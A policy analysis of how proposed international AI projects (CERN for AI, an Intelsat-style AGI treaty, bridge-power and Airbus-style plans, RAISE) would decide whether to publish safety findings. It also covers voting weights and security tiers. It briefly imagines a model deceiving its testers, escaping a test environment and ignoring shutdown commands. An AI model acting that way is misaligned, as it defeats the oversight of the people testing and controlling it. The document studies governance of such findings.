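MAGIC would keep research internal until reviewers approved its release, whereas the most detailed European plan for a "CERN for AI" would make most research open unless the institution had a security reason to restrict it. CERN itself has a stronger rule. Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them "generally available" in some other way. The same sentence bars CERN from any concern "with work for military requirements".

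Article II is an unusually complete publication rule because it covers all of CERN's results, makes them available to everyone and allows no exceptions. It names no body to settle disputes about release, but without exceptions there is little to dispute. CERN's Council sets scientific policy, usually by simple majority, but it could hardly classify a result without breaching Article II. Every member state would have to accept an amendment. The convention's security exception, in Article III, protects only governments, by letting a member state withhold information in its possession if it considers that passing it on would harm its security.

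### Why an AI laboratory could not copy Article II

CERN can promise to publish everything partly because its ban on military work keeps out research that armed forces would need to hide. An AI laboratory cannot separate civilian from military work so easily. If its researchers built a system to find flaws in hospital software so that hospitals could repair them, attackers could use the same system to find the flaws first. A ban on military work would not stop this project, because its purpose is civilian, but a duty to publish would force the laboratory to release the results.

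Requiring peaceful use would not solve the problem, because nobody can enforce that condition on every reader of a paper. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) gives the example of an international nuclear research institute in Dubna, Russia, which declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* says that military use of a technology can be prohibited by contract but not by publication, so CERN shares technology with companies under contracts that rule out military applications.

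Contracts are less suitable for safety findings, because the developers who most need a safety technique may be ones the laboratory would refuse to sign with. Applying a rule like Article II to part of the laboratory would work better. The founders could require publication of all research on, say, how to read a model's internal computations, and exempt research on cyberattacks. Someone would then have to decide which programmes the rule covered.

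### Two security tiers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, proposes dividing research in roughly this way, but without a legal duty to publish. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) argued for a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and left most governance questions to a later report. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) answered many of them. The institution's founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

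CFG's stated aim is trustworthy "general-purpose AI", which can handle many kinds of task, rather than AGI. But it wants the institution to be able to advance the world's most powerful systems one day, and the institution would then face the same publication problem as a joint AGI project.

Juijn and colleagues reserve the upper security tier for models that exceed the institution's risk thresholds, some defensive programmes such as automated cybersecurity and intelligence gathering, and a unit that assesses AI risks. All other research would take place in the lower tier, so a programme would be open unless there was a reason for secrecy. The report gives interpretability research as an example of lower-tier work. MAGIC, by contrast, would vet interpretability research before even scientists in its member countries could read it.

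The tiers would also differ in security. Lower-tier security would stop amateurs and most opportunistic professional attackers. Upper-tier security would be designed to resist organised criminals, disloyal employees and, in some respects, the ordinary operations of the most capable state attackers. Upper-tier security would protect algorithmic improvements as well as model weights. Interpretability is a lower-tier subject, but an interpretability paper that contained such an improvement would also qualify for upper-tier protection.

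"Open" in this plan does not always mean published. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that partial members pay to join and have access only to less sensitive work, including "non-sensitive foundational research". Outside partners would take part in lower-tier programmes depending on their security clearance and how much the institution trusted them. If the institution published every lower-tier result immediately, partial members would be paying partly for papers anyone could read. The fee might cover participation in the research rather than privileged access to its results, but the blueprint does not distinguish between the two.

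### A programme from proposal to release

Petropoulos and colleagues model their research structure on ARPA, the American agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A programme would begin with an open call for proposals or a problem the institution had already chosen. A provisional director would spend three months refining the plan with a panel of independent experts, who would then recommend whether to approve it. If this incubation period went well, the institution's leadership would place the programme in the upper or lower tier.

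The tier would largely determine who did the work. In lower-tier programmes, the programme director would usually fund and coordinate a network of universities, research institutes and companies. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams, with "very limited external collaboration". Some lower-tier programmes might also use in-house teams for practical reasons, such as the need to keep one team together for years.

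Programmes would last five to seven years. At the end, the institution would focus on getting the results used, typically by releasing key breakthroughs as open source or licensing them to companies, and in rare cases by offering them to customers itself.

The weakness of this process is that the leadership assigns the tier before most of the results exist. An interpretability programme in the lower tier might discover in its third year that its tool also shows which parts of a model waste computing power, which a developer could use to train a stronger model for the same money. The blueprint has no procedure for restricting that one finding while the rest of the programme stays open.

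The proposal also lacks a procedure for releasing harmless findings from the upper tier, which may be the more serious gap for safety. Upper-tier teams would work with the most capable models and might be the first to learn that a popular safeguard fails on them. Because these teams would have few outside collaborators, hardly anyone else would know there was something worth publishing.

The blueprint also leaves the timing of release unclear. It does not require researchers to wait until a programme ends before publishing, but it does not guarantee earlier publication. University partners would probably want to publish sooner because their careers depend on publishing, while in-house teams would have less reason to hurry. If a test result from the second year of a seven-year programme were held until the end, it could describe a model that nobody still used.

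CFG's plan protects the supply of safety research by reserving at least a quarter of the institution's spending on computing and staff for "foundational" programmes, such as interpretability, systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, and more reliable reasoning. Programmes on reasoning would develop new architectures and ways of preparing data. These are capability information even when their purpose is to stop a model making things up, since the same method could make a model both more trustworthy and more powerful, as with RLHF. The leadership would set a programme's security requirements separately from its research area, so it could restrict such work, but only for the whole programme.

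### A release rule for models

The blueprint's most precise rule on release concerns models. It has three stages, which Petropoulos and colleagues adapted from a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute:

1. The institution begins by releasing its models openly, so that small companies can build on them.
2. When a model becomes too dangerous for open release, for example because it could help with cyberattacks or synthetic biology, the institution licenses the weights to qualified companies. The companies help fund its programmes in return.
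3. When a model raises extreme security concerns, the institution keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through its own service.

Juijn and colleagues had taken a similar approach a year earlier. If the next generation of models could help someone design biological weapons, the institution would develop them in its upper tier, while work on smaller models could continue in the lower one. They also hoped the institution would supply evidence to help legislators decide when to restrict open models. Much of this evidence would be evaluation results, which legislators at least would need to see.

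The three stages don't work as a rule for papers. The institution could keep a model's weights secret and still publish how often the model deceived its testers. It could also release a model openly without describing an accident that happened during training. The third stage has no equivalent for a paper, because customers can use a model without getting a copy of it, but anyone who reads a method learns it.

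The second stage does have an equivalent, since the institution could share a safety technique confidentially with selected developers. The blueprint comes close to this by allowing the institution to license "key breakthroughs" to companies, with no exception for safety breakthroughs. A licensed safety technique might reach only companies that could pay for it, and people outside those companies might be unable to check whether it worked.

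Selling access would also give the institution a reason to withhold bad news. Petropoulos and colleagues expect the revenue from the third stage could exceed what the research programmes cost, and suggest sharing the benefits among member countries. Publishing an evaluation that exposed a serious flaw in the model could then cost those countries money, which is a good reason not to let the people responsible for the revenue decide alone whether to publish it.

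### What the public would learn

According to the blueprint, some programmes may need secrecy for security, but these "should be exceptions, not the rule". The institution could end a programme if its staff hid information without a clear security reason. However, this threat appears in a passage about how teams share information inside the institution, so a team could comply without publishing anything, as long as it told colleagues everything.

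Petropoulos and colleagues recommend measures for openness towards the public, which they credit to the AI researchers Dean W. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo. The institution would publish safety assessments, disclose the capabilities and goals of its AI (including models still in training), and protect whistleblowers. The blueprint adds public progress reports and public communication about risks.

These measures go well beyond the MAGIC proposal. Disclosure during training is especially valuable because the public would learn about a dangerous ability while the institution could still stop or change the model. It is also the measure that would help rivals most, since they could tell from regular benchmark scores how fast the institution was advancing.

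The blueprint does not resolve this conflict. Models that exceed the risk thresholds belong in the upper tier, but the public would most want to read the safety assessments of those same models. To provide a public safety assessment, the institution could publish the failure rate and test design while withholding the training method, or it could publish a single sentence declaring the model safe. Petropoulos and colleagues say the institution "can" take these measures, but they set no minimum content or deadline.

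Whistleblower protection is also open to interpretation. It might cover an employee who gives a suppressed test result to a newspaper, or only one who takes it to a regulator. The ambiguity matters most for staff in the upper tier, who would have the most alarming information and the strictest duties of secrecy.

One of the institution's expert boards would also audit its most strategic decisions, and the institution would publish parts of these audits, free from management influence. Petropoulos and colleagues justify the focus on strategy by arguing that many public bodies account for every small expense but never explain why they started the larger programme. They also blame added bureaucracy for a decline in the performance of ARPA's successor, DARPA. They are probably right about spending, but safety findings are often small details. A strategic audit might confirm that the institution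 takes deception seriously and leave out an experiment in which a model deceived its supervisors.

CFG's provisions on incidents mostly concern reporting rather than publication. Juijn and colleagues place a unit called RAID (Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure) in the upper tier. RAID would collect information about AI threats from companies and other outside sources, assess the risks, and report them to the relevant national authorities. It would report cybersecurity incidents, for example, to the EU's cybersecurity agency. RAID would be independent of regulators so that companies would be less afraid to report to it. It would also coordinate the disclosure of models' dangerous capabilities, but the report does not specify that this disclosure would reach the public.

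Neither CFG report has a rule on publishing accounts of incidents at the institution itself. By the definition used here, the plan is therefore silent on incident reports, even though the law might require the institution to report incidents to an authority. If one of the institution's own models escaped from a test environment, RAID might analyse the escape and warn several governments, but other developers might still not be told.

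### Which body would decide

The table lists the main powers that Petropoulos and colleagues give the institution's governing bodies, including the powers that come closest to controlling publication.

| Body | Who sits on it | Main powers | Closest power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member Representative Board | One political representative per member country, possibly with a tie-breaking European Commission seat | Appoints and replaces the Executive Director; sets the terms of membership | Approves significant decisions on "scaling and dissemination" |
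| Mission Alignment Board | Independent experts | Audits strategic matters; drafts a plan for changing the governance as AI advances; advises on the choice of programmes | Produces audits that the institution publishes in part |
| Scaling and Deployment Board | Independent specialists | Helps write the safety and security framework and audits compliance with it | Advises on how widely to release models |
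| Leadership | Five directors, under an Executive Director who can overrule the others | Makes all internal decisions | Assigns programmes to security tiers |

None of them has an express power to rule on a single disputed finding. The Member Representative Board comes closest, because "dissemination" could include a major research result. But it would approve only significant decisions proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board, whose tasks concern programmes and models. In one place the blueprint calls the latter the "Scaling and Dissemination" board, which suggests a wider role, but it does not add papers to that board's duties.

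The blueprint also keeps national representatives out of daily operations. They would receive quarterly reports and vote on strategy, with votes weighted partly by how much each country had invested. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments with more control would favour projects that benefit their own industries. For the same reason, a government might vote against publishing evidence that a model was unsafe if the country's largest software company had licensed it, and weighted voting would give the biggest investors the most influence.

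The Mission Alignment Board would be better placed to notice a pattern of unnecessary secrecy, because it would audit the institution independently of management. The board could criticise it afterwards, but the blueprint gives the board no power to order a paper's release.

A dispute over publication would probably go to the leadership, which makes all internal decisions. If the Director of Research wanted to publish and the Director of Security objected, the Executive Director could overrule or dismiss either of them. This would produce a quick answer, but it would leave the decision to someone with a strong interest in the institution's reputation, and the blueprint provides no appeal for the researchers who wrote the paper.

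CFG's plan could fill this gap through its Responsible Governance Plan, which would set out in advance how the institution's oversight should change when its AI reached certain levels of capability, and which could include new bodies. The Mission Alignment Board would draft it, and the Member Representative Board could have the final say. The founders could use it to create a publication committee. They would be wise to do so before the first threshold, because disputes over papers like the interpretability example could arise in the lower tier, years before the institution had built a dangerous model.

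### The CLAIRE proposal and RAISE

CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers now known as CAIRNE, promoted a European CERN for AI before CFG did. Juijn and colleagues cite its proposal along with several others, and report that such plans would typically cost €25 billion to €110 billion and recommend fundamental research on safe and trustworthy AI. That summary is too general to show whether CLAIRE's own proposal calls for open publication or doesn't address it.

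The EU has meanwhile started a much smaller project. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) prepared for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which the Commission launched that November. ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026) described RAISE as a "virtual institute" still in its pilot phase at the end of August 2026. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* noted that RAISE, unlike CERN, would link existing facilities across Europe. Its core is €107 million in research grants, about a three-hundredth of what CFG wanted to spend.

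RAISE favours openness, but its clearest commitment concerns data. EOSC, a European network for sharing research data, will give RAISE's scientists access to datasets in line with the EU's open science principles. Those principles encourage researchers to let others reuse their data, but they do not determine whether a laboratory should publish a test showing that a model can help someone attack a power station. RAISE works largely through grants, so the terms of each grant may matter more to a researcher who wants to publish than any general statement about RAISE.

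Announcements at a Dublin summit in October 2026 had a similar emphasis. The scientific publisher Frontiers promised to prepare 1,000 datasets from EU-funded projects for reuse and to award 100 grants for publishing data, according to *Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support to make Horizon Europe research* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reported that the Commission had also updated its guidelines on using generative AI in research. The guidelines are meant to help scientists use AI tools responsibly and transparently, whereas safety findings concern how the tools themselves behave.

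RAISE's "Science for AI" pillar is closer to CFG's foundational programmes. It covers research on AI itself, so it could produce alignment research. CORDIS's *Apply AI* describes how the Commission invited leading European AI institutes in 2026 to form a consortium and run a pilot of the pillar. Any alignment findings would belong to separate institutes, which might have different publication practices and levels of security.

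RAISE's new academic advisory board is unlikely to settle disputes among them. Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* lists its tasks as recommendations on matters such as research priorities, governance structures and benchmarks. The board could recommend a publication rule as part of its advice on governance, but that would not give it the power to decide individual cases. The European Commission has also postponed the long-term arrangements, planning in *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* to develop RAISE's governance further under the EU budget for 2028–2034.

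In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations asked the Commission to give RAISE a central hub with in-house teams, strict security and tiered access to research with dangerous uses, alongside a network of outside researchers. So far the Commission has built mainly the network. A restricted tier may be unnecessary while RAISE funds specialised models for subjects such as climate science, but it would be harder to add once dozens of institutes were used to publishing freely.

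The original CERN has also joined the initiative. At the Dublin summit, it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral AI to develop what the Commission called the largest foundation model in physics (a model trained on broad data that scientists can adapt to many tasks). Article II, which dates from 1953, requires CERN to make the results of its work generally available but does not mention model weights, so CERN and Mistral will have to decide whether the weights count as a result.

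## Allied and middle-power projects: sharing among members, or no rule

The Centre for Future Generations would sort research into an open tier and a restricted one. Plans for allied and middle-power projects focus instead on who would pay for and control them. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) suggest sharing research findings among member states but propose no rule on releasing them to the public. Forethought's draft treaty is far more detailed about votes and money but has no rule on findings at all.

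### Findings as a benefit of membership

The *Blueprint*, a memo by 29 authors including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models together. These countries have research talent, data and computing power, but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The memo puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. A country outside the top two can adopt foreign systems and depend on their owners, or limit its use of AI and risk falling behind. Abecassis and colleagues argue that only a joint project would avoid both outcomes at a manageable cost.

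They suggest that research findings "could be regularly shared among members", which is not the same as publishing them. The suggestion appears alongside licensing rights in a passage on dividing costs and benefits, so access to research would be part of what a country got for its contribution. They present sharing only as an option and do not specify which findings members would receive, how soon, or whether members could pass them on.

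The memo would allow "research partner" countries as well as founding members, subject to national security risks, but it does not say whether research partners count as members when the partnership shares its findings.

The same passage proposes that members share the intellectual property they develop together, including industrial secrets. According to an endnote, AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets because they avoid revealing crucial technical information. A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, so the partnership would have a reason to share its methods only with members, under a duty of confidence. Members might receive a method like RLHF as either a research finding or an industrial secret, since it would be both, but neither provision would make it public.

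The business plan strengthens this incentive. Abecassis and colleagues see reliable AI as an unmet market need, because valuable industries want confidence in a system before they use it widely, and they want the partnership to specialise in trustworthiness. Its alignment research would then be a large part of what it had to sell, and competitors could copy any method it published. But customers would want evidence that the models were reliable, so the partnership might have a commercial reason to publish its good test results and keep secret any bad results and the methods behind the good ones.

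The authors also hope to recruit researchers who dislike the opacity of corporate AI, and mention an interest in alternatives "grounded in transparency, safety, and democratic legitimacy". People who joined for that reason would probably expect to publish, but the memo doesn't promise that they could. A summary of the memo on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, also mentions scientists' discomfort with development "behind closed doors". It discusses licensing and fast decision-making but not publishing findings. Both texts cite CERN as a precedent for pooling resources, but neither adopts CERN's duty to make its results generally available.

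### Who would decide in a bridge-power project

The main text of the *Blueprint* names no body to settle disputes about findings. It proposes that member states oversee the project while the appointed leadership is free to run it, and it warns against slow consensus. A director might settle such disputes under this arrangement, or the member states might treat them as a matter for oversight.

The endnotes come closer to setting a rule, but only for sharing models. The founding members would decide whether to license a model, run it centrally and give members access, release it openly, or combine these options. The memo assumes licensing for illustration. The endnote does not give the founders the same power over research papers, though they could give it to themselves.

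According to another endnote, a multinational project would spread technology more widely than a single state would, because members with different interests would find it harder to keep withholding everything. This is plausible if any member can release what it knows. But if every member must consent, adding members makes publication less likely, because any of them could object. The argument therefore depends on the voting rule, which the memo leaves to the founders.

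A bridge-power project would at first find it easier than MAGIC to decide what to publish, because it would start behind the leading American and Chinese developers and many of its findings would probably do little to help them build stronger models. The case for secrecy would get stronger if the project caught up. Abecassis and colleagues want it to make "strategic frontier development bets" on new algorithms instead of matching its rivals' spending, and a successful bet could produce a method that nobody else had. A publication rule that suited the project at first might therefore become too open within a few years.

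### Votes under "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's plan, calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built a global system of communications satellites. His draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for nine major decisions, including choosing the company that develops the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. Releasing a safety finding is not one of the nine, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could decide alone whether to publish an alignment paper, a test result or an account of an accident.

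The treaty introduces its list of major decisions with the word "include", so a member could argue that publishing a dangerous finding is also a major decision. However, the treaty names nobody to settle that argument.

Two other provisions might bring in the two-thirds rule indirectly. The project would own the intellectual property in all its work, and transferring those rights to a private company is a major decision. So the United States would need a two-thirds majority to give one company the commercial rights to a safety technique, but it might need only its own votes to publish the technique for everyone. The project would also need a two-thirds majority to approve its "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety measures linked to how capable its models are. Members could include a duty to publish evaluation results in that policy, though the draft doesn't call for one.

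Even the two-thirds rule might not restrain the United States. Each member's votes depend on its share of the equity. MacAskill gives the United States 52% and the other founding members 15% between them, reserves 10% for countries in good standing, and lets other countries and companies buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries are in good standing if they have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Companies that buy equity get a share of the profits but no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds.

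| Who holds the 23% open to buyers | Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Two-thirds reached alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries hold all of it | 100% | 52.0% | No |
| Countries hold 10 points and companies 13 | 87% | 59.8% | No |
| Companies hold all of it | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies hold all of it, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |

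If unsold equity carried no votes, the American share of the votes would also be 67.5% at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%. The United States could then make major decisions alone, and it would keep this power as long as no more than 78% of the equity carried votes, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds. To end it, other countries would need to buy slightly more than one percentage point of the equity if the reserved 10% carries votes, or more than 11 points if it does not. The draft does not say whether the reserved 10% carries votes. It presents the 10% as a benefit for countries outside the project but lists influence over decisions only among the benefits for members.

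The main text of the plan would also require two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty names nine founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. But the treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If governments signed the draft as it stands, the United States could in some circumstances release a model's weights without the support of any ally.

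Adding publication to the list of major decisions might not lead to more openness. With 52% of the equity, the United States would always have more than a third of the votes, so it could block any release that needed two-thirds. The founders could instead require a two-thirds vote to withhold a safety finding. Findings would then be published by default, and if all the equity carried votes, the United States would need the support of members with nearly 15% of the votes to keep one secret.

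### What the original Intelsat shared

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members that joined the satellite organisation Intelsat under its founding interim agreements of 1964 received free access to all inventions, technical data and information. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen important kinds of decision also needed at least 12.5% from other members, or in some cases 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days.

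The permanent agreements of 1971 (available online from the Government of Malta) were more precise. When Intelsat paid for work with a significant element of research, it had to secure the right to see all the resulting inventions and technical information, and to disclose them to its signatories (member governments or the telecommunications bodies they chose) and to others within the member countries. These recipients could use the information free of charge for Intelsat's satellites and the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree fair terms with the owner, usually the contractor that did the work. Intelsat could not discriminate between signatories, and on request it had to tell any signatory what information was available.

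Intelsat's Board of Governors could allow an exception in an individual case if following the rule would harm the organisation and would break an earlier promise that the contractor had made to someone else in good faith. The board tried to decide unanimously. If it couldn't, a decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors regardless of their votes. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, so the United States could not decide alone or block a decision that nearly everyone else supported. Legal disputes between Intelsat and its signatories went to arbitration if they were not settled within a reasonable time.

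Intelsat therefore had a default, a standard for exceptions, a body to grant them and a way to challenge that body's decisions on legal grounds. These rules covered sharing within the member countries and did not require Intelsat to publish anything to the world, but they are more complete than the corresponding parts of the *Blueprint* or of MacAskill's draft treaty, which borrows Intelsat's name. The draft treaty keeps the weighted votes and the American majority of 1964 but not the members' right to technical information. It offers members a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the chance to buy advanced chips, but does not promise them access to the research.

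A joint AGI project could adapt the 1971 rule by giving every member free access to any finding it needed to use the project's models safely, and negotiating other uses separately. A warning that a model ignores shutdown commands would clearly qualify, but a training method that made models both safer and more capable would be harder to classify, because members could use it to build their own systems.

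However, such a rule was easier to apply to satellites than it would be to AGI. Forethought's report notes that Intelsat struggled to obtain technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms export restrictions, and predicts that AGI will have much greater military importance. It suggests that a few founding members could have full access to the technology and a larger group more limited access. It leaves open how a project should stop dangerous capabilities from spreading while encouraging the spread of beneficial ones, and any publication rule would have to address much the same problem.

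MacAskill presents his treaty as an interim arrangement, so members could return to the subject later. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat's members used their own renegotiation to reduce American control. But outsiders might most need an AGI project's safety findings before the permanent terms took effect.

### A partnership led by Washington

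Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would develop advanced AI, up to and including AGI. Cost is one of his main arguments. He expects the most expensive training runs to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecast computing clusters costing more than $1 trillion by 2030. Belfield thinks a cluster of that size would probably be beyond any company's means and require state backing. A project that depended on state money and security would probably also come under state secrecy rules.

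Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven criteria. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. He presents these rankings as a contribution to an open debate. The security ranking matters for publication because a partnership worried about leaks might be reluctant to release anything that would help a rival interpret stolen material.

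Allies would have less formal power in this partnership than in MacAskill's. Belfield thinks the members are unlikely to decide by vote or consensus. He expects the United States government to notify and consult its allies and companies, and then decide. The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave. The United States depends on the Netherlands and Taiwan for parts of the chip supply chain, and Belfield adds that Britain and Canada have valuable AI researchers. These countries could slow an American project by withholding their resources, or even start a joint project of their own, although he doubts that East Asian allies could risk losing American military protection.

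This leverage may work for large questions, such as whether to deploy a system that could threaten other countries, but it is poorly suited to a dispute over one paper. A government that wanted to publish a worrying test result would hardly leave a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars if Washington refused, and Washington would know this. The founding agreement would need to give allies a right to publish, or at least a right to an independent review.

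Belfield also describes how a joint project could share information with rivals. The project would have to tell its own members when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and which data and how much computing power it would use. It could pass some of this to adversaries, in ways that did not help them spy, to reassure them that it was not secretly preparing an attack. China might therefore receive notice of a training run that the public in member countries never heard about. This information concerns training runs, not safety findings, but a project could use the same channel to warn a rival about a dangerous accident.

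Belfield expects more openness than there was in the Manhattan Project, which the American government hid even from its vice-president. A programme this large would provoke public debate in several countries, and allies would want evidence before they agreed to risky steps. Both would help with accountability, but neither requires the project to publish its safety findings. Voters can debate the cost of a programme without seeing its safety tests, and allies can examine evidence confidentially.

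### Airbus for AI and open models

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial middle-power plan, modelled on the company European governments set up to compete with American aircraft makers. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom would form a "Public AI Company" from their existing national laboratories and companies. It would share computing power and expertise, build frontier models and sell access to them. Each country would have its own entity to adapt the models to local languages and deploy them.

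An article in the Dhaka Courier and the Taipei Times (2025) describes the proposed laboratory as dedicated to training a family of open-source base models, which are general models that developers can train further for particular uses. Tan and colleagues distinguish models with open weights from fully open-source models, whose developers also share their training methods and data. They want the company to win allies in the open-source community, but they regard open source as a way of producing software, not as a business model. They also want the company's leaders to base commercial decisions on customers' needs.

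A laboratory that released fully open-source models would publish capability information that most joint projects would keep secret, whether or not it had a rule on safety findings. Outsiders could make up for some unpublished evaluation results by testing the models themselves, though they would have to repeat expensive tests that the laboratory had already run. They could not discover an accident inside the laboratory, or a flaw that its staff had corrected before release.

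In *Airbus for AI*, the national companies would own and deploy their own versions of the models after additional training. Much of the work on making a model refuse harmful requests happens at this stage, so many safety findings could belong to the national companies. A Spanish company might publish a failure that its Japanese counterpart would keep confidential, even though both had built on the same base model.

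Tan and colleagues cite the transparent governance of CERN and the European Space Agency and the open data policies of the Human Genome Project as models for public accountability. The genome project is a useful precedent for releasing research data, but a less useful one for releasing test results that would also help attackers.

Brookings proposes that middle powers support their AI industries through binding, reciprocal public procurement, which would give companies reliable customers and data from real use. As customers, governments could also demand test results before buying a model. The public would see those results only if the contracts or national law required it.

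### Silent proposals

MacAskill's plan has no rule on sharing or publishing alignment research, evaluation results or incident reports. The project would certainly produce evaluation results, because the plan's draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that developers have "extensively tested and evaluated". The *Blueprint* has a sentence on sharing research findings, which covers alignment research and could cover an evaluation that researchers wrote up as a study. It has no rule on incident reports, or on publishing any of the three kinds of finding.

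If a proposal has no rule on publishing safety findings, rules written for other purposes would determine whether a finding is published. MacAskill proposes hiring one or more companies to develop the AI, so a confidentiality clause in a contract might prevent their employees from publishing. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States, where the government might classify the results. The project would also own its intellectual property, which could give it a legal basis to stop a member from releasing a paper. None of these rules would require anyone to consider how useful the finding was to people outside the project.

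Several pressures make it awkward for such projects to promise to publish. The most obvious is the risk of leaks, which applies to the industrial secrets that Abecassis and colleagues would share among several countries as much as to Forethought's models. This risk mainly concerns capability information, so it could justify careful review of a paper about training methods, but it is a weak reason to have no rule on publishing a safeguard's failure rate.

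A plan that needs American participation also has to be acceptable to the US government. A duty to publish would limit the United States' freedom and could force it to reveal weaknesses in systems it used for defence. However, Intelsat's history suggests that the United States can accept obligations to share information when it leads a project. In 1964, when it had a large technological lead and most of the votes, it agreed to give members free access to technical information.

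The texts are also at an early stage. MacAskill calls his note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The *Blueprint* leaves choices to the founding members, and Public AI (2025) describes *Airbus for AI* as an idea that its team is still developing and discussing with policymakers. A full publication policy would be too much to expect at this stage. However, a draft treaty sets the American share of the votes to the nearest percentage point and specifies where the computers should be, so its early stage does not explain why it omits what the project would tell the public about safety.

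Governments could correct this with a short document. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching the United States, because they would have more bargaining power together. When forming it, they could agree on a default for safety findings and on who may override it. Once they had committed their money and chips to the project, they would have less to bargain with.

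## Joint safety institutes and treaties that restrict research

A project that builds powerful AI has to protect information about capabilities, and publishing a safety paper always carries some risk of revealing it. Other plans avoid this risk by having states pool only their safety research, and publishing the results is a major purpose of these plans. A stricter proposal is a treaty that halts dangerous AI development everywhere and also controls research, so governments could forbid some work before it produced any results to publish.

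### A project that does only safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an AI Safety Project, an international body that would give safety research more money, people and coordination. Safety research is a public good that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, so states may spend too little on it unless they fund it together.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also contains a short publication rule, under which safety-relevant insights "should be publicized for international use" and member states could jointly own other commercially valuable innovations or license them cheaply. Those other innovations would be the benefit of joining, which is nearly the reverse of the bridge-power *Blueprint*, where research findings are a benefit of membership.

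Under this rule, the project would probably have published RLHF, the training method that made OpenAI's models better behaved and more useful. Members would keep only "other" innovations, so a safety technique would be public even if companies would pay for it. But the rule separates findings by their relevance to safety and their commercial value, not by whether they would help someone build a more powerful system, which is the main worry in a closed project. The rule also suits research better than test results. An "insight" could be a general lesson, such as that models behave better when they recognise a test, but it is less clear that the word covers one company's model failing a test.

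The project would attract researchers with its international standing, computing power, engineers, and access to models. That access could bring back secrecy, because a body that only studies safety has to borrow the most advanced models from the companies that build them. A company that lends an unreleased model will probably want to read papers about it before publication. The founders could limit the secrecy by giving companies a short review period and letting them remove only details of a model's design.

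*International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends broad membership in the long run, so that developers around the world recognise and use the research. Broad membership would make borrowing harder, because a company that trusts researchers from allied countries may refuse to admit researchers from a rival country.

The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation would create a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in 2023. A single laboratory could manage with one review office, but in a network, two laboratories might make the same discovery, and if one published it, the other's decision to withhold it would have little effect. A network would therefore need common rules for what its laboratories publish and what they tell one another beforehand.

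Governments already have a looser arrangement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its *Mission Statement*, the heads of the member institutes, which test and study AI for their governments, say they plan to share the most relevant results of their safety research "as appropriate", which leaves each institute free to hold back almost anything.

### What rivals could work on together

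*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks a country takes when it does safety research with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the country. It might expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two countries write together.

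They applied these four tests to four fields in which governments or experts already cooperate or have called for cooperation.

| Field | Examples | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about chips and data-centre security; a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, common definitions of an AI incident, joint scientific reviews | States may push for standards that favour their own companies |
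| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computing clusters | A partner may use it to build stronger or harmful systems, or tamper with it |
| Evaluations | Benchmarks, attempts to make a model misbehave | Testing techniques may also improve a model; some tests require secret knowledge |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the less challenging fields. Verification methods mostly confirm claims already made about a system, and protocols mostly record what all the partners know. The researchers added that countries should not necessarily avoid the other two fields.

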